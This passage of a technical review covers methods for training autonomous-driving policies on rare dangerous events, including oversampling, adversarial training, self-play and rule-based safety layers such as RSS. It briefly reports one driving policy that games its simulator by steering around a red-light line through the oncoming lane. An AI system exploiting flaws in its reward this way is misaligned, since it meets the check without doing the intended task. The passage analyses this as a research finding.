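Frank, Mannor and Precup brought importance sampling into reinforcement learning (RL) for this purpose in 2008. They assumed that a rare event happens independently of the agent's actions and that the simulator can change its probability. If the natural probability in some state is $\varepsilon$ and the simulator raises it to $\hat{\varepsilon}$, the training program multiplies each update by

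$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat{\varepsilon} & \text{if the event occurs} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat{\varepsilon}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The average update in each state is then the same as at the natural frequency, but the program needs far fewer steps to estimate it accurately.

Their method estimates the value of a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) extends the idea to learning a better policy for a computer network whose servers occasionally fail. If failures are simulated only at their natural rate, the program may wrongly learn that backups aren't worth the storage they use. For each state, the program tracks how much of the estimated value comes from failures and how much from everything else, and uses the two amounts to set how often it simulates a failure there.

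In the earlier braking example, the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and a policy that follows closely crashes in 1% of those cases. The penalty for a crash is 100,000 points, so following closely has an expected penalty of 0.1 points. A longer gap would prevent the crash but adds a 1-point penalty for lost time. If the simulator makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all encounters and the program applies no weights, the expected penalty for following closely appears to be 500 points, and the policy learns to keep the longer gap. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 brings the expected penalty back to 0.1 points. A designer who prefers the longer gap can raise the crash penalty, which sets the trade-off explicitly instead of letting it depend on how often the simulator samples hard braking.

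Oversampling does less harm once a danger is visible. If the gap ahead is closing fast, the car should brake whether this happens once a year or once a minute. Oversampling distorts earlier decisions, such as how closely to follow or how fast to pass a row of parked cars, because the right choice then depends on how likely the danger is.

### Oversampling bad conditions without losing the successes

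Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the shortage of events worse because the usual method learns only from the worst episodes. If the objective covers the worst 1%, the method discards 396 of every 400 episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem, called blindness to success. When the policy happens to try a good strategy, the resulting episodes aren't among the worst, so the program never learns from them.

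They demonstrate this in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the guard and gives a better result in the worst 5% of episodes. With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to prefer the long route. It took that route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those was ever in the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst 5% consisted entirely of episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target. These all had a return of −32, so there was no difference to learn from and the gradient was zero.

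Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, makes two changes. It learns from all episodes at first, then gradually narrows to the worst ones over the first 80% of training. At the same time, it uses the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used to estimate crash rates, to shift the simulator towards conditions that produce bad episodes. The agent therefore meets many guards while it can still learn from the episodes that avoided them. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short route, and with only the shifted simulator, it still failed to learn the long one. It learned the long route with both changes.

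CeSoR was also tested in a driving game in which the car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and sees the leader's movements 0.7 seconds late. The leader chooses a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% each time. CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its policy kept a longer distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under ordinary training. About 4% of episodes contain hard braking, so the game doesn't test the method on events that happen once in a million episodes.

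CeSoR uses weights to restore natural frequencies and draws a fifth of each batch from unaltered conditions. Greenberg and colleagues kept every weight between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability, but those limits would be a serious problem with rarer events. In the braking example above, the correct weight is 0.0002, so a minimum of 0.2 would make each oversampled crash count 1,000 times as much as it should.

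### Replaying risky moments

Many RL programs store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, draws some steps more often than others. If the buffer holds $N$ steps and the program draws step $i$ with probability $P(i)$, multiplying its update by $1/(N P(i))$ gives each step the same average weight as uniform sampling would.

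In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use prioritised replay to train more often on steps with a high risk to anyone on the road. They measure risk by combining the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and use a Lagrangian method to limit the total. They report lower risk than their baselines in scenes from real traffic datasets. However, the program calculates the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded future paths, with some random noise added, whereas a car on the road would have to predict those paths.

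Suppose the buffer contains 10,000 cases of driving past a waiting car at normal speed, ten of which ended in a collision with a cost of 1,000. The average cost is 1. If the program replays the collisions 20 times as often without weights, the estimated average rises to about 20. With a budget of 5, a Lagrangian method would keep raising the penalty until the policy slowed down for every waiting car, although the original behaviour was well within the budget. Correct weights remove this error, but the estimate is still based on only ten collisions.

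### Training against an adversary

An adversary is a second learned policy that earns a reward for making the driving policy fail. As the driving policy improves, the adversary can look for new weaknesses, so training doesn't run out of failures. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, give the clearest account of how training against an adversary can go wrong. They started with a policy trained by imitation to follow another car on a motorway with a two-second gap. The adversary drove the car in front and earned more reward as the gap shrank. They limited its speed and braking so that every collision was avoidable.

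Some versions of the training penalized the policy for departing from the original policy's actions. Kuutti and colleagues then tested each finished policy in ordinary traffic and against newly trained adversaries, over 2,500 episodes per adversary.

| Training | Average gap, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.0 s | 0 | 800 |
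| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, with penalty | 3.3 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, with penalty | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning adversaries, with penalty | 2.0 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries, with penalty | 2.0 s | 0 | 320 |

Kuutti and colleagues didn't weight the adversarial episodes by their natural frequency, but kept ordinary driving normal by penalising the policy for departing from the original one. Without this penalty, the policy avoided every collision by staying an average of 585 metres behind the vehicle ahead, which is useless in traffic. A policy trained with the penalty against one fixed adversary crashed in nearly every episode against new ones. Training against 25 adversaries that kept learning reduced collisions by 90% and left the gap in ordinary driving unchanged. Training against 50 adversaries worked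 less well, and Kuutti and colleagues suggest this was because the total number of training episodes stayed the same, so each adversary had fewer.

An adversary can also interfere with what the car perceives. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARRL, a method in which the adversary may alter the measured positions and speeds on at most five steps of a 30-step episode. The adversary learns when to attack and which acceleration to provoke, then uses the driving policy's gradients to find a small change to the measurements that provokes it. The driving policy trains on batches in which half the steps come from attacks. A constraint limits how much its response to an altered observation may differ from its response to the true one.

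The test was a simulated left turn across traffic. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Size of the alteration | PPO (ordinary RL) | SAC-Lagrangian (safe RL) | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 50.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.07 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 38.7 |

CARRL is far more resistant to these attacks, but its training does not restore perception errors to their natural frequency. Without attacks, it drove more slowly than PPO, averaging 10.98 metres per second compared with 12.97. Neither had a collision, so CARRL's extra caution brought no measurable benefit in ordinary traffic.

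Wei and colleagues also attacked the policies at every step. CARRL had a collision rate 26.83% lower than a version trained on continuous attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. Since both rates were lower, more runs must have ended without a collision but before the car reached its target lane, probably because it hesitated too long.

In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary controls traffic in scenes from Waymo's recordings. The method, ADV-0, repeats four steps:

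1. A network trained on ordinary traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle.
2. The program estimates the driving policy's return against each path by comparing it with the policy's most recent paths in that scene.
3. It selects a path, favouring those with a low estimated return, and trains the driving policy in the resulting traffic.
4. It compares pairs of proposals and adjusts the network to prefer the more harmful one, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic.

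The ideal adversary for this objective has the distribution

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\, e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

where $J(y)$ is the driving policy's return against path $y$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. A path that lowers the return by $10\tau$ therefore becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as common relative to a harmless path. The driving policy trains directly on this distribution without weights. A very low temperature selects the most harmful path almost every time, and it produced worse policies, probably because the adversary overwhelmed them early in training. A high temperature made the traffic too random to expose weaknesses consistently.

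### Self-play at very large scale

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from each other. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a simulator at Apple called GIGAFLOW. They used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world. The program gave each road user different reward weights instead of using scripted dangerous scenarios. As a result, some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights and a few were willing to drive against traffic. A road user could see the others' positions and speeds but not their weights or destinations.

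At the American rate of one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles (about 858,000 kilometres), 1.6 billion kilometres of driving would include only about 1,900 crashes. Reckless simulated drivers raise the number, but most of the data is still orderly driving as the policy improves. The training program therefore discards up to 80% of the samples, removing those with the smallest advantage (how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic predicted).

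Filtering out small advantages can exaggerate danger. Suppose a manoeuvre is as good as the policy's average behaviour and ends in a crash once in 100 attempts. The 99 safe attempts each have an advantage of +1 and the crash has −99, so they cancel. If the filter removed the 99 small advantages, only the −99 would remain and the policy would learn to avoid the manoeuvre. The size of this effect in practice depends on the filter's cut-off. The simulated traffic can also mislead the policy, because its mix of driving styles comes from reward weights the designers chose and not from measured traffic. If simulated drivers run red lights more often than real ones, the policy may hesitate at green lights.

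In simulated traffic made up of its own copies, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. It also outperformed the best earlier policies on three benchmarks without training on any of them. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged their policy to be at fault in only five of these, and attributed most of the rest to simulated vehicles swerving into it or to scenes that began with a collision. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the five alone amount to at least one at-fault collision per 880 kilometres. Part of the difference from 3 million kilometres arises because the Waymax scenes contain perception errors and are probably busier than average driving. But the 3 million kilometre figure also measures safety only among drivers that all learned the same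 habits.

Policies trained this way may also fail to coordinate with people. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for real-world use, and adds a reward for driving like a model of human drivers. *TerraZero* criticises GIGAFLOW for using only synthetic maps and road users with uniform dynamics. The criticism about dynamics seems overstated, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated lorries, bicycles and pedestrians and gave vehicles different turning circles.

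Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the result in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with mixed success. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in the CARLA simulator. On one set of routes, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The gap doesn't refute the original result, because their networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had at most 630 years of experience. The better policy had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GIGAFLOW and lost most of its points for other reasons.

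Some of the policy's failures came from gaps in the simulator, which marked a red light with a line across the car's lane and penalised the policy for crossing it. In 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. More training in this simulator would not correct this behaviour, because the simulator rewarded it.

### Training in scenes rebuilt from recordings

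Self-play usually gives the policy exact positions rather than camera images, so it can't prepare a camera-based system for glare or a half-hidden pedestrian. Developers can instead turn recordings into three-dimensional scenes and render new camera images as the policy leaves the recorded path. The policy can then learn by trial and error. RAD, a 2025 system trained this way, was tested in reconstructed scenes that it had not trained on. Its collision rate was about a third that of policies trained by imitation.

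Rendering takes a lot of compute, and *SimScale* (2025) lists the compute needed for interaction and the realism of the simulation as limits on combining such scenes with self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) finds that direct RL from camera images is too inefficient for large networks, and instead uses a form of DAgger, in which the network learns from an expert's corrections. It reports that the resulting skills transfer to real camera images after light adaptation of the perception system.

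Rebuilding a scene doesn't preserve how often it occurs on the road. If developers search their logs for the most dangerous 0.03% of miles and use them for half of the training, restoring the real frequencies requires a weight of 0.0006 for each dangerous sample and about 2 for each ordinary one. Without these weights, the policy may become overly cautious, which may explain why BC-SAC made less progress along its routes after training only on the hardest segments.

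### Testing on events that training did not produce

The easiest test of such a policy, drawing more events from the generator that trained it, overstates safety because the generator produces only some of the ways to crash. Suppose it produces hard braking and cut-ins, which cause 60% of a policy's crashes on the road, and training prevents 90% of these. Crashes in the generator's test would fall by 90%, but crashes on the road would fall by only 54%, or less if the policy's new caution led to more rear-end collisions. A policy can also overfit to a particular adversary, as the 2,490 collisions in Kuutti and colleagues' test show.

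ADV-0's results are stronger evidence of a general improvement because they include tests against generators its policies never trained against. The table gives the percentage of runs with a crash, averaged over six RL algorithms. "Recorded traffic" means the original scene without an adversary, and CAT, SAGE and the heuristic are other ways of generating dangerous traffic.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
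|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| ADV-0 | 37.4 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| SAGE | 33.9 | 30.7 | 26.3 |
| Heuristic | 31.0 | 26.1 | 21.7 |

In every kind of traffic tested, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed 22% to 30% less often than policies trained on recordings. They also completed more of their routes in recorded traffic (74% against 69%), so they didn't avoid crashes by staying still. In a separate set of dangerous scenes from real logs, near misses fell from 90% of runs to 63% when the other vehicles could react. That measure excludes collisions, so it could fall if near misses turned into crashes, but the policies also kept larger safety margins and needed emergency braking less often.

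These tests all used one simulator, and the adversarial ones create danger through other vehicles' movements, so they don't show whether the policy would handle a sensor failure better. Crashing in 16% of runs through recorded traffic is also far from acceptable. The paper derives a lower bound on the return in real traffic, but it is too loose to help. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the bound subtracts 140 times the largest possible value, multiplied by the square root of the divergence between adversarial and ordinary traffic, so it guarantees nothing unless that divergence is below about 0.00005.

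A separate test should use a generator built with different data and methods, and it should include types of failure that developers deliberately left out of training. For example, if the training adversary only brakes and cuts in, the test could include pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. The test should also include ordinary traffic and measure progress, since the policy that stayed 585 metres behind passed both of Kuutti and colleagues' collision tests.

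Developers should freeze the policy before this test. If they score 50 equally safe versions and keep the one with the best result, that result will overstate its safety by about 2.2 standard errors on average. They can still train new adversaries against the frozen policy, as Kuutti and colleagues did, because the policy can't adapt to them. Once developers retrain the policy on the failures, the next version needs a new test.

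Even a well-separated simulated test doesn't show whether a policy will work in a real car. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies in one simulator and tested them in another, CARLA, where the policies made no meaningful progress until the researchers randomly varied how strongly each training vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. They intend to put a policy in a real car in Tartu but have not yet reported a road test. The results for CeSoR, ARC, CARRL, ADV-0 and GIGAFLOW also come entirely from simulation, so they don't establish how much any of these methods would reduce crashes on a road.

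## Safety rules placed outside the learned policy

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed taking safety out of the learning altogether, rather than giving a policy more rare events to learn from. Large crash penalties make training very noisy, so they split the driving policy into a network that learns what the car should try to do and a planner, with no learned components, that restricts the car to permitted actions.

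### Learned wishes and hard constraints

They write the policy as

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

The learned part, $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$, turns the situation into a set of "Desires": a target speed, a position across the road, and a label marking each other vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of. The planner, $\pi^{(T)}$, turns the Desires into costs. If the label is "give way", for example, a path has a higher cost when it reaches the crossing point less than half a second after the other vehicle. The planner rejects any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time, then picks the lowest-cost path from the rest.

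A badly trained network might select a reckless merge, but the planner would still return a path that satisfies the constraints. These constraints apply to every path, whereas safe RL usually limits only the average cost. Designers can then base the reward on completing the merge smoothly, without adding a very large crash penalty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data. They do not report a crash rate.

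The constraints in that demonstration were also incomplete, because each planned path lasted only one second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) covers 20 metres in that time but needs 25 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A path could therefore satisfy every constraint and still leave the car unable to stop for an obstacle just beyond the end of the path.

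### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a rule that covers the whole future. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines when a situation is dangerous and what each driver must then do. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

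Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If a wet road allows the rear car to brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 59 metres. At 40 metres, it could hit the stopped leader at about 23 mph.

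The wet road would probably limit the leader's braking too. If the leader could brake at no more than 6, 50 metres would be enough, but the car behind can't measure how well the leader's brakes and tyres work. Larger distances also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. The table's figures are for cars that are all 5 metres long and keep exactly the required distance.

| Assumption | Distance | Time gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
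|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4, leader at up to 8 | 40 m | 2.0 s | 1,590 |
| Rear car brakes at 3, leader at up to 8 | 59 m | 2.9 s | 1,130 |
| Rear car brakes at 4, leader may stop instantly | 65 m | 3.3 s | 1,020 |

When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must keep to the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The proof that it never hits the car in front uses induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and the formula ensures that if it responds as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, it either returns to a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

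RSS defines a sideways distance in the same way, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too small. Two cars can therefore drive side by side in their own lanes. Other RSS rules cover right of way and limited visibility.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, since other drivers can still hit it. Even this guarantee depends on how others behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, states that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

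### Shields, barrier functions and reachability

A shield computes the set of actions that satisfy the safety constraints in the present state, and replaces any action the policy proposes from outside that set. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield only returns actions from this set. The proof holds for any learned planner, but it assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that the car starts in a state from which a safe action will always remain available. In their driving example, a laser scanner detects obstacles with a simple geometric method, and the car brakes if the learned system has missed one. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the equipment. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, it would detect an obstacle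 70 centimetres high from 50 metres away, but the guarantee would not cover a plank 15 centimetres high at any distance. The example also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

Shields can also protect a policy during training. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, predicted the movements of other vehicles at an intersection and blocked any action that might lead to an overlap. They trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns and recorded no collisions, although more turns ended in a timeout as training went on. Their risk formula gives a much weaker guarantee than this record suggests. With one other vehicle and the margin in their worked example, it allows a failure probability of up to about one in 115, and it assumes that other drivers aren't trying to cause a crash.

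A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. At every moment, a program chooses the control closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

so $h$ may fall quickly far from the edge, slowly near it and not at all on it. For a stationary obstacle, $h$ could be the distance to the obstacle minus the car's braking distance. Take a car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8, with $\gamma$ at 1 per second. It may hold its speed 45 metres away, must brake by at least 4 at 35 metres and by 8 at 25 metres. A car that starts inside the safe region stays there, provided that the equations describe its motion correctly and its brakes can always deliver what the condition demands.

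A barrier can fail if it is written for the wrong model of a vehicle's motion. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), such a barrier left 29% to 35% of episodes unsafe. The paper instead learns both the model and the barrier from data. With the learned barrier as a filter, a planner that had been unsafe in 12 of 200 test layouts was unsafe in none, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. In a simulated control task in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), however, another learned barrier kept only 46.4% of 1,000 runs safe.

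Reachability analysis computes the states from which a collision is unavoidable if other road users do their worst. For each state, it finds the smallest safety margin $\ell$ that would ever occur if the car chose the best controls $u$ against the worst disturbances $d$:

$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min_t \; \ell(x_t)$$

*ConDR* (2026) describes a simple filter of this kind, which leaves the policy in control while $V$ is positive and otherwise applies the best avoiding action. If $V$ is exact or an underestimate, a car that starts with a positive value never collides, as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed limits. A related method computes all the positions that other vehicles could reach. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere along a 20-metre stretch after two seconds. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the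 Worst* (2026), the car follows a new plan only if it leaves a fallback path that is safe against every such movement. Otherwise, it takes the fallback path from the previous step.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of quantities grows. Dividing each of four quantities into 100 values gives 100 million states, and eight quantities give $10^{16}$. Researchers therefore often train a network to approximate $V$, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the network is. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns such an approximation from recordings of extreme driving, but leaves moving obstacles and changing road grip to future work.

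### Collisions and lost progress in driving tests

*DualShield* (2026) compares several methods on a task in which the car has to settle into a target lane among other vehicles:

| Method | Success | Collisions | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner without a shield | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
| Cautious predictive controller | 0% | 0% | Never completed |
| DualGuard, an earlier shield | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s |
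| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |

Here a shield removed the collisions and added 0.4 seconds. However, all the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests few trials. Each planning step also took 0.78 seconds on average, which is slow for a car in traffic.

*AutoAgent0* gives a more detailed account of what a safety check costs. It adds components one at a time to a learned planner called SparseDriveV2 and tests each version on the standard and altered routes of *Fail2Drive*:

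| Version | Collisions per route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based check of each path | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| All of these, with perfect scene information | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The check alone removed 79% of collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car can only slow down or stop when every path fails the check. Better detection prevented more collisions and removed false alarms that had stopped the car. In the last component, a language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round a blockage, which must pass the same check. This completed more routes than braking but caused almost three times as many collisions. The language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, so it is better suited to a car that is stuck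 than to one about to crash.

The same paper reports that adding RSS braking to the planner reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% on 160 routes. However, the program replaced the planner's path only when the alternative scored higher on a formula that also rewards progress, so it could keep the original path even when RSS required braking. The result is therefore not a fair test of RSS as a hard constraint.

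A safety layer can also help a car get further along its route. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds path refinement and an overlap check to a planner called VAD. Over 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the average share of each route completed rose by 15.8 percentage points. Because the cars drove further, collisions per kilometre fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62. The cars still collided about once every 180 metres, so the result comes from a very weak planner. On the first 36 routes, removing the overlap check raised collisions from 10 to 17 with almost no change in distance, which is good evidence that the check itself prevents crashes.

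Some systems described as shields are not hard constraints. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that blends the policy's action with a safer one according to the estimated risk. If the policy's action is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the safer action is to brake at 6, and each has half the weight, the car brakes at only 2. The method succeeded in 85% of test episodes in the MetaDrive simulator, but its design does not rule out collisions.

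### Rarity returns as a broken assumption

If a proof is correct and the software follows it, the car can cause a crash only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. Therefore

$$P(\text{crash caused by the car}) \le P(\text{an assumption fails})$$

Failures of this kind may be rare, because the formula combines several worst cases that seldom occur together, so one broken assumption need not cause a crash. Suppose the leader in the RSS example hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, decelerating far harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². A car 40 metres behind would hit it at about 32 mph if it braked at 4 m/s², but would stop with 2.6 metres to spare if it braked at 8 m/s².

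If one in 100 failures of the assumption ends in a crash, developers can measure how often it fails with a hundredth of the driving that counting crashes would take. But the failure rate is only an upper limit on the crash probability. Developers still have to use track tests, simulation or real crashes to find the share of failures that end in a crash.

Road grip is an especially difficult assumption. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the leader is on a dry patch, the formula requires a gap of 206 metres. No car could keep that distance everywhere. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) considers using separate parameters for many narrowly defined sets of conditions, but the car could still choose the wrong set. If it uses its wet-road setting on black ice, the safety proof does not apply, because it assumes more grip than the road provides.

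A rule also can't protect anyone whom the car fails to detect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose at least two independent sensing systems, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings could then support a rate of one fatality per billion hours. This claim depends mostly on the systems failing independently. If each system has a dangerous miss once in 30,000 hours and the misses are independent, both fail together about once in 900 million hours. If 1% of the misses share a cause, such as dense fog, the joint rate rises to one in 3 million hours, and it would take far more than 100,000 hours of recordings to discover this.

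Bansal and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when their shield uses the learned system's lane detection to ignore obstacles in other lanes. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same camera images and laser scans, so the same glare could disrupt both.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) discusses learned safety filters, which use past data to establish which actions are safe. If the car enters a state unlike any in the data, it remains hard to prove that the car will always have a safe action left.

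### Rules that stop the car or forbid the best escape

If engineers made the assumptions cautious enough never to fail, the car might hardly move. Suppose a rule requires the car to be able to stop for a child who steps out from behind any parked car 5 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car could go no faster than 9 mph on any street with parked cars. If the rule considered only children who appear at least 15 metres ahead, the limit would be 21 mph. To choose between these distances, designers have to estimate how often children step out at close range and decide how much delay is acceptable. They therefore need probabilities to decide which assumptions are reasonable, even though the rule contains none.

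A safety filter can avoid some excessive caution by inferring what other drivers intend. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a filter that does this and intervenes less cautiously in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. If a filter stops guarding against a manoeuvre because the other driver seems unlikely to make it, it depends on that inference being right, even in unusual cases.

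A hard rule may also forbid the least harmful action. The 2016 planner rejects every path that leaves the roadway, so it would not swerve onto an empty verge to avoid an oncoming lorry. RSS is more flexible. If another driver has behaved improperly, it requires the car to take evasive action when this would avoid the crash without endangering anyone else. The manoeuvre must still comply with the responses RSS requires to all other road users. If the only way to escape a head-on collision at 40 mph is to scrape the car alongside, RSS doesn't treat the swerve as legal.

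Designers could rank the rules so that the car may cross a lane marking to prevent an injury. Comparing an unavoidable scrape with a probable head-on crash is harder, because it requires estimates of probability and severity. The decision then resembles weighing harms against each other, which hard constraints were supposed to replace.

### Why defenders prefer stated assumptions

Defenders of RSS accept that its assumptions can fail, but argue that people can read, debate and check them, which they can't do with the risks implied by a network's parameters. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua want regulators to set the response times and braking limits, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. A regulator could decide that drivers may assume the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and measure how often real cars brake harder.

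With stated limits, investigators can also assign responsibility after a crash. They could check the log to see whether the car kept the required distance and braked at 4 m/s² or more within half a second. If it did both, they would look for the cause in the braking of the car ahead, the road surface or the sensors. An average collision rate, however low, can't show whether the car behaved correctly in a particular crash.

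The proof also still holds after developers retrain the network, as long as the shield doesn't depend on the planner. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua point out that changing one line of planning code could invalidate billions of test miles. Not having to redo the proof is perhaps the best argument for keeping the shield separate from the learned policy, although new software may still lead the car into situations where an assumption fails more often. Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need such runtime limits, and note that most published work still offers better benchmark scores instead of formal guarantees.

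However, a car that follows every RSS rule but brakes abruptly whenever someone cuts in might be hit from behind more often than a human driver. Under RSS, the drivers behind would be responsible, but the crashes would still injure people. Crash records would have to include collisions that the rules attribute to someone else, because otherwise a fleet could comply perfectly and make the roads less safe without the records showing it.
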